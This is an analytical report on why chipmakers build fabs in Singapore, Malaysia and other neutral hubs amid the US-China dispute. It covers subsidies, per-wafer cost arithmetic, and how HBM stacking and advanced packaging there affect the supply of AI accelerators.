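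How long the investment lasts depends on what is driving it. If the dispute brings the factories, a lasting truce would slow construction. If AI demand does, the hubs are benefiting from a boom and will lose investment in any slump. If subsidies do, a richer government can outbid the hubs. The record fits a mixture of the three. Whether a company builds at all depends largely on demand, while where it builds depends heavily on existing industry and public money. The dispute gives companies an extra reason to look outside China and Taiwan.

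### How a company chooses a site

Companies seldom start a fab without commitments from customers. Long-term contracts cover all the capacity in VSMC's first phase, according to 魏's report on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, *〈世界法說〉新加坡12吋廠第一期產能完售 資本支出降至67億美元*. One customer is also supplying some of the machines, according to 洪's *台積電加持！世界先進新加坡廠新增代工矽中介層 打入CoWoS供應鏈*. A customer that commits this much can probably influence where the machines go.

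Machines make up most of a fab's cost, and the same few companies sell them everywhere. The choice of country therefore affects construction costs, running costs and the share a government pays more than it affects the price of the machines.

In Europe, the share of a chip factory's cost that the government pays is often public. Infineon, a German maker of power chips, received about €1 billion in subsidies for a €5 billion factory, or 20% of the cost, according to Evertiq's *Infineon opens €5 billion Smart Power Fab in Dresden* (2026). It is getting €319 million, or 29%, for a €1.1 billion project in Austria, as Ridder (2026) reports in *Infineon steckt 1,1 Mrd Euro in Massenfertigung von GaN-Leistungshalbleitern in Villach*.

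Singapore has traditionally used low taxes to compete for investment. Its normal corporate rate is 17%, and the government can offer an expanding company a much lower one. In 2025 Singapore began to apply a 15% minimum tax to large multinationals, which made those low rates worth less. It has therefore added a tax credit for up to half of certain investment costs, and pays any unused credit in cash. The government does not normally publish what each company receives.

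Fabs also need an uninterrupted power supply. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant lost more than a month of production and Samsung lost roughly $300 million. Fabs also need a lot of very pure water, and Singapore supplies its fabs with recycled water.

Engineers and suppliers are harder to provide quickly. A new fab needs people who have already run one, and nearby firms that can deliver gases and repair machines. This favours places that already have fabs. The companies behind Singapore's recent mature-chip fabs were all there before they built them. UMC opened its first Singapore fab in 2004, GlobalFoundries took over an established local foundry in 2010, and Vanguard and NXP each had a stake in an older plant.

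Finally, a company has to consider legal risk. Choosing a neutral country does little to reduce it, because US and Chinese controls affect a fab in Singapore much as they affect one in Germany.

### What a wafer costs in a fab of about $8 billion

VSMC's owners originally expected to spend $7.8 billion on a fab that could process 55,000 wafers a month, according to NXP (2024). In May 2026 Vanguard lowered both figures, to $6.7 billion and 44,000 wafers, but The Straits Times still gave the cost as $7.8 billion when the fab opened. Some of the difference may be the cost of machines that the customer is supplying, in which case the whole fab cost more than $6.7 billion.

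The cost and capacity figures are VSMC's. The other inputs are assumptions:

- The fab recovers its capital cost over five years, or 60 months.
- It can run at full capacity from the first day.
- It uses 90% of that capacity in a good period and 60% in a bad one.
- The government pays either nothing or 25% of the capital cost at the start.

Under the original plan of 55,000 wafers a month, running at 90% of capacity for five years would yield 55,000 × 60 × 0.9 = 2.97 million wafers. The $7.8 billion capital cost spread over those wafers is about $2,626 per wafer.

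| Case | 2024 plan: $7.8 billion, 55,000 wafers a month | 2026 plan: $6.7 billion, 44,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% use, no grant | $2,626 | $2,820 |
| 90% use, 25% grant | $1,970 | $2,115 |
| 60% use, no grant | $3,939 | $4,230 |
| 60% use, 25% grant | $2,955 | $3,172 |

Under the 2024 plan, the grant saves about $657 per wafer, but the fall in capacity use adds $1,313. A fab with the grant could run at as little as 67.5% of capacity before its wafers cost more than those of an unsubsidised fab running at 90%.

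The calculation leaves out wages, power, materials and interest. It also makes the fab look better than it should, because VSMC does not expect to reach full capacity until 2029. But the range of capacity utilization is realistic. UMC used 85% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *UMC reports 17% increase in YoY second quarter revenue* (2026), and about 65% in early 2024.

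The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what neutrality is worth. Suppose a fab running at 90% loses a Chinese customer that takes a tenth of its output and finds no replacement. It then runs at 81%, and the capital cost of each remaining wafer rises by 11%, to about $2,918. If being in Singapore instead of an allied country prevented that loss, that location would be worth about as much as a 10% grant. An allied government could match this advantage with a subsidy smaller than the ones Germany and Austria have paid.

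### Singapore: three new fabs in an old industry

GlobalFoundries opened a $4 billion expansion in Singapore in September 2023. It added capacity for 450,000 wafers a year, bringing the company's total there to about 1.5 million, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries opens $4 billion Singapore expansion*.

UMC announced a $5 billion fab in Singapore in 2022. It was expected to begin operations in 2024, according to an article carried by the Economic Development Board (EDB), Singapore's investment promotion agency. Commercial production started only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan semiconductor firm UMC pours billions into Singapore* (2026). Demand for UMC's chips had slumped in between, and Singapore's neutrality did not protect the project from that.

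The new fab now makes 12,000 to 13,000 wafers a month and should eventually reach 30,000. UMC's two older phases in Singapore make about 60,000, and the whole site is running at over 90% of capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *多元產能需求驅動 台灣半導體廠擴大新加坡布局*. UMC is already equipping the next phase, which should start production in the second half of 2028. It will initially make photonic chips, which use light to carry data.

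VSMC has moved faster, turning an empty site into a finished fab in 22 months, and production should begin in the first quarter of 2027. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, though it makes far more advanced chips.

Government subsidies must cover less than about 40% of VSMC's cost. Vanguard is putting in $2.4 billion and NXP $1.6 billion. Subsidies are to cover only part of the other $2.7 billion, which is 40% of the total, with the rest coming from loans and customer deposits and fees, 洪 reports. Tax breaks would be additional.

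AI demand has already changed what the fab will make. When NXP announced the fab in 2024, it was meant to make chips for cars, industry, consumer goods and mobile phones. In May 2026 Vanguard added silicon interposers, the dense wiring layers that connect an AI processor to its memory. Interposers take more processing steps and more machines, and cleanroom space is limited, so the fab will process fewer wafers than planned. Leuh Fang, chairman of Vanguard and VSMC, says the cut had nothing to do with weak demand, according to 世界新聞網's *世界先進董座：8吋廠產能徹底爆掉 短缺將延續數年*.

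AI demand therefore did not bring VSMC to Singapore, but it has filled the fab sooner and made the business more valuable. It may also bring a second fab. Fang told reporters that VSMC was considering another plant in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs*. He expects the shortage of mature chips to last for years, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells manufacturing capacity.

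Singapore can't keep adding fabs indefinitely, because each one leaves less land and power for other uses. The country covers about 735 square kilometres, less than half the area of Greater London, and gets about 95% of its electricity from imported gas. From 2019 to 2022 the government stopped approving new data centres, largely to save power and land, but continued to welcome fabs. That looks like a sensible choice, since chipmaking provides close to 6% of national output and more than 35,000 jobs.

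### Malaysia: a packaging country that wants fabs

Anwar's 2024 plan, the *National Semiconductor Strategy*, is meant to move Malaysia from packaging chips towards designing and making them. According to the strategy document, published by the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, the government set aside more than RM25 billion over a decade, partly to improve existing fabs and attract new ones.

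That sum is about $5.7 billion, less than the cost of VSMC alone, and it must also cover training and help for local companies. Japan promised TSMC about ¥1.2 trillion, roughly $8 billion, for two fabs in Kumamoto.

The Malaysian government's statements about fabs don't quite agree. The first phase of its semiconductor strategy was to attract at least RM500 billion of investment, with foreign investors putting their money into fabs and chipmaking tools, according to *Govt wants semicon sector to move up value chain from OSAT forte* from MIDA, the national investment agency. But MIDA's *National Semiconductor Strategy to guide industry up value chain* reports that the minister responsible, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said fabs might come only in the third phase, because they cost so much and the state had limited funds. The second statement seems more realistic.

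From January 2024 to June 2025, Malaysia approved RM70.7 billion of investment under the strategy, 14% of the first-phase target. Foreign companies accounted for RM64.1 billion. These figures are for approved investment, not money spent, and come from sponsored content on Reuters, *Malaysia a soaring semiconductor opportunity*.

The RM70.7 billion also includes projects that the strategy did not cause. The article lists Infineon's silicon carbide fab in Kulim, in the northern state of Kedah, among the successes. Silicon carbide is useful in electric cars because it handles high voltages better than silicon. Infineon announced the first phase of the fab in February 2022 and an expansion in August 2023, both before the strategy existed. Customers paid about €1 billion in advance to support the expansion.

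The other large project is Intel's. In December 2021 the company said it would spend RM30 billion, about $7 billion, over ten years, mainly on advanced packaging in Penang. Four years later Anwar said the new packaging complex was 99% complete and that Intel would invest another RM860 million.

Chinese companies have also invested in Malaysian chipmaking. The packaging company Tongfu has owned most of a former AMD plant in Penang since 2016, and in 2021 a Beijing investment fund bought 40% of SilTerra, a foundry in Kulim that makes mature chips. In Johor, the best-known Chinese investments are in data centres, which make Malaysia more important in AI but don't add to its chipmaking.

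Malaysia's central aim is to make chips instead of only packaging them, but progress is slow. In February 2026 Economy Minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir said the country was still focused on packaging, according to Malay Mail's *Putrajaya aims to press on with Arm Holdings deal amid MACC probe* (2026). He was defending an agreement that gives Malaysian companies access to chip designs from the British company Arm. Two companies had received access by then, and the anti-corruption commission was reviewing complaints about the deal.

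Training is going somewhat better. By June 2026 Malaysia had trained 21,391 engineers and technicians, 36% of its target of 60,000 by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *大馬拚半導體產業升級 累計培訓逾2萬名高科技人才* (2026). But it trained only 3,329 of them in the first half of 2026. To meet the target by the end of 2030, it would have to train about 4,300 people every six months, nearly 30% more than it did in that period. The ministry says the industry still depends on foreign companies' technology.

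The US Commerce Department promotes the strategy to American exporters. *Malaysia Semiconductors*, from its International Trade Administration, lists AI computing infrastructure among the things they could sell. But BIS, another agency in the department, now requires a licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia.

### India, Vietnam and the Gulf

India is the clearest case of a government trying to build a chip industry with subsidies. Under the national programme, the central government pays half the cost of an approved fab, and the state where it is built usually adds more, so the company can pay less than a third. In the worked example, a 50% grant would cut the capital cost per wafer from $2,626 to $1,313 for a fab running at 90% of capacity. The subsidised fab's use could fall to 45% before its capital cost per wafer matched that of an unsubsidised fab at 90%.

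India may need to pay this much because a company building there has to train most of its workforce and bring in many of its suppliers, whereas Singapore already has trained workers and suppliers.

Most of the ten approved projects that Taiwan's representative Tung counts are packaging plants. Only one is a large silicon fab, which the Indian company Tata is building in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip. India's government approved the fab in February 2024, with a planned cost of about $11 billion and capacity of 50,000 wafers a month.

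In India, packaging plants have started first. The Indian company CG Semi opened a pilot line in August 2025, and Micron's packaging and testing plant in Gujarat followed in early 2026, while Tata's fab was still under construction. India's next chip programme dates from July 2026, so it can't explain the decisions to build these plants.

India's record suggests that very large grants can bring a first fab to a country with almost no chip industry. It is weaker evidence on whether neutrality attracts fabs, because it is doubtful that India counts as a neutral hub.

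**Vietnam** has chip packaging plants but no working commercial fab. Intel has run a large assembly and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City since 2010, and the American packaging company Amkor opened a $1.6 billion plant near Hanoi in 2023. The military-owned telecoms company Viettel broke ground on the country's first fab in January 2026 and planned to start trial production at the end of 2027. Intel shelved an expansion in 2023, and Reuters reported at the time that the company had raised concerns about power supplies and bureaucracy, which have little to do with the dispute.

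**The Gulf states** have more money than the other neutral countries but no significant fabs. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had discussed factories in the United Arab Emirates that might cost more than $100 billion in total. The obstacles included the need to purify desalinated water, a lack of engineers and American worries about where the chips would go. Saudi Arabia has a less ambitious programme to attract 50 chip design companies by 2030.

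Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, Mubadala, has been the main owner of GlobalFoundries since the company began in 2009. GlobalFoundries planned a fab in Abu Dhabi but dropped the idea, and its fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Capital and neutrality are therefore probably not enough to attract a fab.

### Did the controls come first?

If US controls caused these investments, the investments should come after the first broad controls of October 2022.

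| Project | Announced | Before or after the October 2022 controls | Main demand at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | Mid-2021 | Before | Worldwide chip shortage |
| Intel packaging, Penang | December 2021 | Before | Intel's own processors |
| Infineon, Kulim, first phase | February 2022 | Before | Electric cars and renewable energy |
| UMC, Singapore | February 2022 | Before | Phones, cars and connected devices |
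| Infineon, Kulim, expansion | August 2023 | After | Electric cars and renewable energy |
| VSMC, Singapore | June 2024 | After | Cars, industry and phones |
| UMC, Singapore, next phase | July 2026 | After | AI data centres |

The controls can't have caused the first four. The most likely cause is the chip shortage of 2020–2022, when the pandemic raised demand for electronics and carmakers had to stop production lines because they couldn't get enough simple chips. The article published by EDB gives the same explanation, followed by demand for electric vehicles, solar panels and AI.

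But the dispute began before the October 2022 controls. The United States put tariffs on Chinese chips in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, so even in 2021 a company had reasons to avoid adding capacity in China. The October 2022 controls cannot have caused the earlier projects, but the wider dispute could have.

The case that the dispute brought a factory is strongest for VSMC. Three weeks before the project was announced, the Biden administration said it would double the tariff on Chinese chips to 50%. Three weeks is too short to plan an $8 billion fab, but the companies had already watched the tension build for years. Kurt Sievers, then NXP's chief executive, gave cost, control of supply and "geographic resilience" as reasons for the investment. The last probably refers at least partly to China and Taiwan.

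In late 2024, however, NXP said it was looking for ways to have chips made in China for customers there who wanted them made locally. It was therefore not relying on Singapore to reach Chinese customers, which weakens the idea that it chose Singapore because a neutral country can sell to both sides.

UMC says its 2026 expansion is meant to meet AI-driven demand. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's UMC raises 2026 capex, expands Singapore and Taiwan fabs* (2026) reports that the board approved more cleanroom space in Singapore and a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the same plan. Building in Taiwan too would be odd if UMC were mainly trying to escape the risk of a conflict over the island.

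### The same companies are building in allied countries

UMC is not unusual. The main companies investing in fabs in Singapore and Malaysia have also been building in the United States or in places aligned with it:

- NXP owns 10% of a TSMC-led fab in Dresden, Germany, which the partners announced ten months before VSMC.
- Infineon began its own Dresden fab in 2023, while it was building in Kulim.
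- GlobalFoundries broke ground on a new fab in New York State in November 2026.

NXP has joined two fab projects, one in Singapore and one in Dresden, that are close to a controlled comparison. Both fabs use TSMC's technology, and each should process around 40,000 wafers a month, though the Dresden fab is to make somewhat more advanced chips. NXP evidently regards both a neutral country and an American ally as acceptable places to build. The Dresden fab costs more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying about half. Singapore has not published what it paid, which makes the comparison less informative.

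In October 2026 TSMC agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $2 billion over five years to make silicon interposers. GlobalFoundries could have chosen its large site in Singapore, where VSMC is about to make interposers, but the work will go to New York, according to CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*.

Building costs alone do not explain that decision. GlobalFoundries (2026) puts the initial investment in the new New York fab at about $10 billion for 900,000 wafers a year, or $11,100 per wafer of annual capacity. The company's 2023 expansion in Singapore cost about $8,900 per wafer, a fifth less, though prices have risen since. The New York project has $570 million in state incentives, plus Japanese government-backed investment under a trade initiative with the United States that could provide up to $21 billion for two fabs. No neutral hub has offered comparable support.

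TSMC's choice is stronger evidence, because the company makes the chips that matter most for AI. According to *Exclusive Interview* (Ho, 2026), Singapore tried to attract a TSMC fab, but the company did not commit. TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with a substantial share for the United States. Singapore's three recent mature-chip fabs cost $15.7 billion together, about a quarter of TSMC's expected spending for the year.

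Other rivals plan to spend on a similar scale. American projects announced since 2020 total $500 billion or more. In late 2025, the chairman of SK hynix's parent group said the company's planned complex in Yongin, South Korea, might need 600 trillion won, roughly $400 billion. Some of this money may never be spent, but most new chip capacity is clearly going to the United States, China and America's partners.

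Singapore looks more successful for its size. Its three fabs amount to about $2,600 per resident, compared with roughly $1,500 for all the announced American projects. The Singapore figure excludes Micron's memory plants there, which are an even larger investment. A small country can do very well from a modest share of the industry, and that probably describes Singapore's position better than the claim that neutrality is drawing production away from allies.

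### What studies of "connector" countries found

Economists have looked for the same pattern in trade as a whole. They use the term "connector country" for a non-aligned country that trades with two rival blocs and attracts investment from both. The term fits Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam well.

In *Changing Global Linkages*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) looked for connectors using a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade based on factors such as their size and distance apart. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the American-leaning and Chinese-leaning blocs fell by about 12%, and cross-border investment by about 20%, compared with trade and investment inside each bloc.

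The paper found that connector countries were becoming more important as links between the blocs, but warned that they did not necessarily make supply chains more diverse or reduce dependence on the other side. Its estimates cover trade and investment in general, so they do not show that the pattern extends to chip factories.

A second paper, *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (Freund, Mattoo and colleagues, 2023), uses more detailed product data, taken from American import records for 2017 to 2022. China's share of US imports fell from 22% to 16%, which the paper attributes to US tariffs. The countries that replaced China tended to be closely tied to Chinese supply chains and were buying more from China themselves.

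Alfaro and Chor (2023), in *Global Supply Chains*, found that the shift also came with higher prices. Where China's share of US imports of a product fell by five percentage points, the price of the same product rose by 9.8% from Vietnam and 3.2% from Mexico. This correlation suggests that buying from a second source can be expensive, though buyers may have moved to better versions of the product.

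Import records are a poor guide to where companies build fabs. US customs can treat the country where a chip was packaged as its origin, so Malaysia's exports could rise sharply without a new fab. Many chips also enter the United States inside servers and phones, which customs records separately.

Beltran (2026), in *Can Southeast Asia pitch itself as an ‘all-in-one’ chip hub?*, names AI demand and US-China rivalry as the two forces behind South-east Asia's export boom, but their effects can't be separated using the export figures. Beltran reports that in 2023 the region exported $42.2 billion of chips and chip parts to China and $15.1 billion to the United States. Its chip industry consists mainly of assembly, testing and packaging, and some of the goods will have already crossed several borders.

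The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2023 examined about 300,000 foreign investments in new facilities between 2003 and 2022, and treated chips as one of several strategic industries. Investment in those industries increasingly went to countries politically close to the investor's own. Flows into Asia began to fall in 2019 and had recovered only slightly by the end of the period, while those into the United States and Europe held up better.

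Those data end before VSMC and most of the AI boom, and they group chips with other industries, but they fit what TSMC has done since. Justin Feng, an HSBC economist whom EDB quotes, still thinks South-east Asia could eventually gain the most from companies rearranging their Asian supply chains. He may be right about packaging and mature chips. For him to be right about leading-edge fabs, a company like TSMC would have to accept the kind of offer from Singapore that it has so far declined.

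## How much the hubs' factories add to the supply of AI chips

Singapore and Malaysia can increase the supply of AI chips without a leading-edge fab if they expand another stage of production that limits supply. The two plants most likely to do this are a factory in Singapore that Micron is fitting out to stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and one in Penang that Intel has begun using to package large processors. Other countries also make most of the AI server parts that Singapore and Malaysia now produce.

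### Why doubling one stage can add nothing

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so companies can finish only as many accelerators as the production stage with the least capacity allows. Suppose each accelerator needs two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), eight stacks of HBM and one place on an advanced packaging line. The capacities in this example are hypothetical.

| Stage | Monthly capacity | Accelerators it allows |
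|---|---|---|
| Processor fabs | 2.4 million dies | 1.2 million |
| HBM makers | 6.4 million stacks | 800,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 1 million packages | 1 million |

Output is the smallest number in the last column, 800,000. If a country built enough fabs to double the supply of processor dies, output would still be 800,000. Doubling the packaging capacity would not raise it either. Doubling the supply of HBM would raise output by 25%, to 1 million, where packaging would become the limit.

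HBM is also made in stages. A fab first makes memory chips called DRAM on wafers. A packaging plant then thins the chips, stacks them on a base chip and connects the layers. Suppose the fabs in the example make enough DRAM for 7.2 million stacks a month, but the packaging plants can assemble only 6.4 million. If a new plant raised stacking capacity by 25%, to 8 million, there would still be only enough DRAM for 7.2 million, so accelerator output would rise by 12.5%, to 900,000. Singapore is in roughly this position, because Micron will stack memory there but makes its DRAM elsewhere.

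In practice the limit is a little flexible. Companies can draw on inventory, sell a version of a chip with less memory or change the packaging method, although the last two take months of design work.

A stage with spare capacity can also become the scarcest if a large factory closes. If packaging capacity in the example fell by half, accelerator output would drop from 800,000 to 500,000. Supply may therefore fall a lot if a country's factories stop, even when expanding them would add little.

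### Memory, packaging and processor wafers are all short

With demand still exceeding supply, Nvidia is trying to get more wafers, advanced packaging and substrates (the small circuit boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server), according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Rental prices also point to a shortage. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper processors, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

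**Memory** is probably the stage with the tightest supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Higher memory prices may explain part of the increase. UDN's *台灣美光先進封裝與測試二廠正式啟用 深化AI時代高頻寬記憶體布局* reports that Micron has already sold most of the HBM it can make in 2027.

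**Advanced packaging** is in short supply even though TSMC is expanding quickly. Analysts cited in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect its CoWoS capacity to double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. Customers are still taking orders to other packaging companies. TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, and some tools now take eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Testing is another bottleneck, according to the same report. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

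Processor wafers are also scarce. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on its October 2026 earnings call that the company normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but is building several more fabs for the 3-nanometre process that Rubin uses (transcript by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻).

Epoch AI's forecast that the memory shortage would last through 2027 still looks reasonable, although these reports don't rank the stages. If the forecast is right, more HBM would at first mean more accelerators, but packaging or processor wafers would probably become the limit soon afterwards.

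### What the hubs make for an AI server

Singapore and Malaysia contribute at many points in the supply chain, mostly outside the accelerator. The last column is a judgement based on how many suppliers exist and how busy they are.

| Part or step | Examples of plants | Share of world supply | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM packaging | Micron, Singapore | None until 2027 | Hard, because only three companies make nearly all HBM |
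| Advanced processor packaging | Intel, Penang | Small now; all of Intel's sites may reach about a tenth by the end of 2028 | Hard, because designers build a chip around one packaging method |
| Flash storage | Micron, Singapore | Probably about an eighth | Hard during the current shortage |
| Power-control chips | GlobalFoundries and UMC, Singapore; Infineon, Kulim | Not known for AI servers | Moderate; many companies make them, but buyers must test a new version |
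| Substrates | AT&S, Kulim | Not known; Japan and Taiwan are much larger | Hard for the largest AI chips |
| Optical parts | Coherent, Ipoh; GlobalFoundries, Singapore | Not known | Moderate, but harder for lasers |
| Testing | Intel and contract firms, Penang | Small for Nvidia's newest chips | Hard while testing machines are busy |
| Server assembly | Wiwynn and Supermicro, Johor | Not known | Fairly easy, because many countries have similar plants |

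The estimate for flash is an inference. Micron had roughly 13% of world flash revenue in 2025, and Singapore is its main site for making flash chips. AI servers use flash drives to store training data and save copies of a model during training. A flash shortage can delay a server, but extra flash doesn't increase the number of accelerators.

Power-control chips convert the electricity that enters a server to the low voltages its processors need, and each server contains many of them. Mature fabs in several countries can make them. However, a replacement usually needs a slightly different circuit, and the server maker has to test it before using it in a machine that may cost millions of dollars.

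Substrates are closer to being a bottleneck, but the largest new supply for Nvidia will come from Taiwan. Nvidia says the Taiwanese company Kinsus will raise the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia in Taoyuan to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the additional capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia has a similar agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes substrates in South Korea and Vietnam, so Vietnam may get some of the work. In Malaysia, the Austrian company AT&S makes substrates for AMD's data-centre processors.

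Optical parts turn electrical signals into light so that thousands of accelerators can exchange data. An analyst on TSMC's October call said networking lasers were in short supply. A plant in Malaysia that made more of them could help data centres install larger systems, even though it would make no accelerators.

### Micron's two plants in Singapore

Micron's HBM plant in Singapore is the clearest case of a neutral hub adding capacity at a stage of chip production where it is scarce. Micron began building the plant in January 2025 and announced then that it planned to start operations in 2026. The first machine was installed on 19 November 2026, and Micron expects the first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). UDN's *美光星國HBM封裝廠 首部機台移入* puts the total investment at about $7 billion.

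That is early compared with similar projects. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) finds that, of six new packaging and substrate plants, only Micron's has a firm calendar date before 2028. SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana has slipped by a year, to the second half of 2029. Singapore's lead comes partly from an earlier start, but it still matters to customers who need memory in 2027.

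Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said at the plant's groundbreaking that Micron had invested more than S$40 billion in the country since 1998. The plant stands beside Micron's existing flash factories, which don't make the DRAM that goes into HBM. Micron makes its most advanced DRAM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, so the chips to be stacked in Singapore will most likely come from Taichung and Hiroshima.

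A typical stack might therefore start as a wafer in Hiroshima, go to Singapore for stacking, and then to Taiwan, where TSMC would join it to a processor. The finished accelerator could then go to Johor for assembly into a server. Only the stacking and the server assembly would happen in neutral hubs.

Micron hasn't published the plant's capacity in stacks, so estimating its effect on world supply requires an assumption. If the plant let Micron make 50% more HBM, and Micron's 18% share of HBM revenue roughly reflects its share of volume, world supply would rise by 0.18 × 0.5, or 9%. With memory as the scarcest stage, accelerator output could also rise by up to 9%. That would be a large contribution for one plant, but much of it would be due to the fabs that supplied the DRAM.

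Finding that DRAM may be difficult. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so to make more HBM, Micron must either make much less memory for phones and laptops or build new fabs. It is spending ¥1.5 trillion (about $9.3 billion) to expand in Hiroshima, mainly for HBM (Hsiao, *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*, 2026). But it won't start installing tools in the new cleanroom until the second half of 2028 (Evertiq, *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility*, 2026). In early 2026, Micron expected its new fab in Idaho to produce wafers sooner, in mid-2027.

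The second Singapore project is larger but less relevant to accelerators. In January 2026 Micron began building a flash memory fab that should cost about $24 billion over ten years and start producing wafers in the second half of 2028. It will eventually have 700,000 square feet of cleanroom on two storeys. Micron (2026) says it will adjust the pace of expansion to demand, so a slump could slow the planned spending. If the fab opens on time, it will do so slightly before most of the industry's other new flash capacity.

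Micron's other sites show which parts of the work it has kept outside the hubs:

| Location | Main work | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Flash wafers, and HBM stacking from 2027 | $7 billion HBM plant; $24 billion flash fab |
| Taiwan | DRAM wafers, HBM packaging and testing | Second packaging and testing plant opened in October 2026; construction of another factory paused |
| Japan | DRAM wafers, including for HBM | $9.3 billion expansion, with tools from late 2028 |
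| India | Assembly and testing of memory chips | Tens of millions of chips in 2026, hundreds of millions in 2027 |
| United States | DRAM wafers | More than $250 billion of investment through 2035 |

Micron's $250 billion US commitment is about eight times the two Singapore investments combined, although it covers a different period and includes technology as well as fabs. The investment supports Micron's long-term goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). Micron's plant in India is also growing quickly, and chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra says its capacity already exceeds the memory needs of India's whole laptop market (The New Indian Express, 2026). The plant assembles finished DRAM and flash products, which are useful in servers but don't replace HBM.

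Micron has stopped building Fab 11E, a factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan, because of a dispute with a union over profit-sharing. UDN's sources think Micron may put more of its next expansion in Singapore if the dispute continues. They also say it could adapt production lines there for HBM, but Micron would not comment on whether it might make DRAM in Singapore. If Micron did make DRAM there, Singapore would supply the memory chips as well as stack them, making its contribution to AI compute much more significant.

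### Advanced packaging in Penang and Singapore

Intel's new plant in Penang, PG18, could relieve the shortage of advanced packaging. It has started its first phase of operations, and its opening ceremony is due in January 2027. UDN's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機* reports that Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation there in 2027 and 2028. The building has 710,000 square feet of cleanroom, so the main constraint now is how fast Intel can equip it and win customers.

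Intel's packaging method, EMIB, connects processors and memory through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, while TSMC's CoWoS usually places the chips on a larger interposer. A new version, EMIB-T, also sends power vertically through the bridges, which helps supply enough current to accelerators with the latest HBM. Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900–1,000 for CoWoS on a Rubin-class accelerator (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*).

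Intel has begun producing the first large EMIB-T packages and has qualified HBM from three suppliers for them, according to UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* (2026). Intel expects production to rise quickly in 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* notes that Intel hasn't said how soon each method will be available in quantity in Malaysia.

The analysts who forecast TSMC's capacity expect Intel's EMIB-T to reach the equivalent of 40,000–45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028. They expect 260,000 from TSMC and 110,000 from companies such as Amkor and Taiwan's ASE. Intel would have 10–11% of the total. Penang's share would be smaller, since Intel also packages chips in New Mexico and is working with Amkor to expand EMIB assembly.

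Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so Intel can't simply take over that work in Penang. The plant might still help Nvidia indirectly. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) says Intel's EMIB-T packaging suits the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design. If those companies moved some chips to Intel, Nvidia could use the packaging capacity they freed at TSMC.

Besides VSMC's interposers, Singapore has a smaller packaging project. Taiwan's Powertech plans to invest $400 million in a packaging venture with the American chip designer Broadcom. The venture could begin production in 2028, according to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*. Powertech is pursuing a method that packages chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, which wastes less material. Companies still have to show that this works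 for the largest AI chips.

### If production stopped in Taiwan

If every chip factory in Taiwan closed for six months from December 2026, Nvidia would lose nearly all its supply of new accelerators, because it depends on Taiwan for processors, packaging and most testing. Micron would lose its Taiwanese DRAM and HBM packaging, but SK hynix and Samsung could keep making HBM in South Korea.

Existing stocks would delay a shortage only briefly. TSMC's inventory at the end of September equaled 82 days of its costs. Much of it was probably unfinished wafers inside its own fabs, and a blockade would trap finished chips there too. Server makers elsewhere could keep working until they used up the accelerators they already had. A reasonable guess is that most would run short within weeks or a few months, because buyers are taking chips as fast as Nvidia can ship them.

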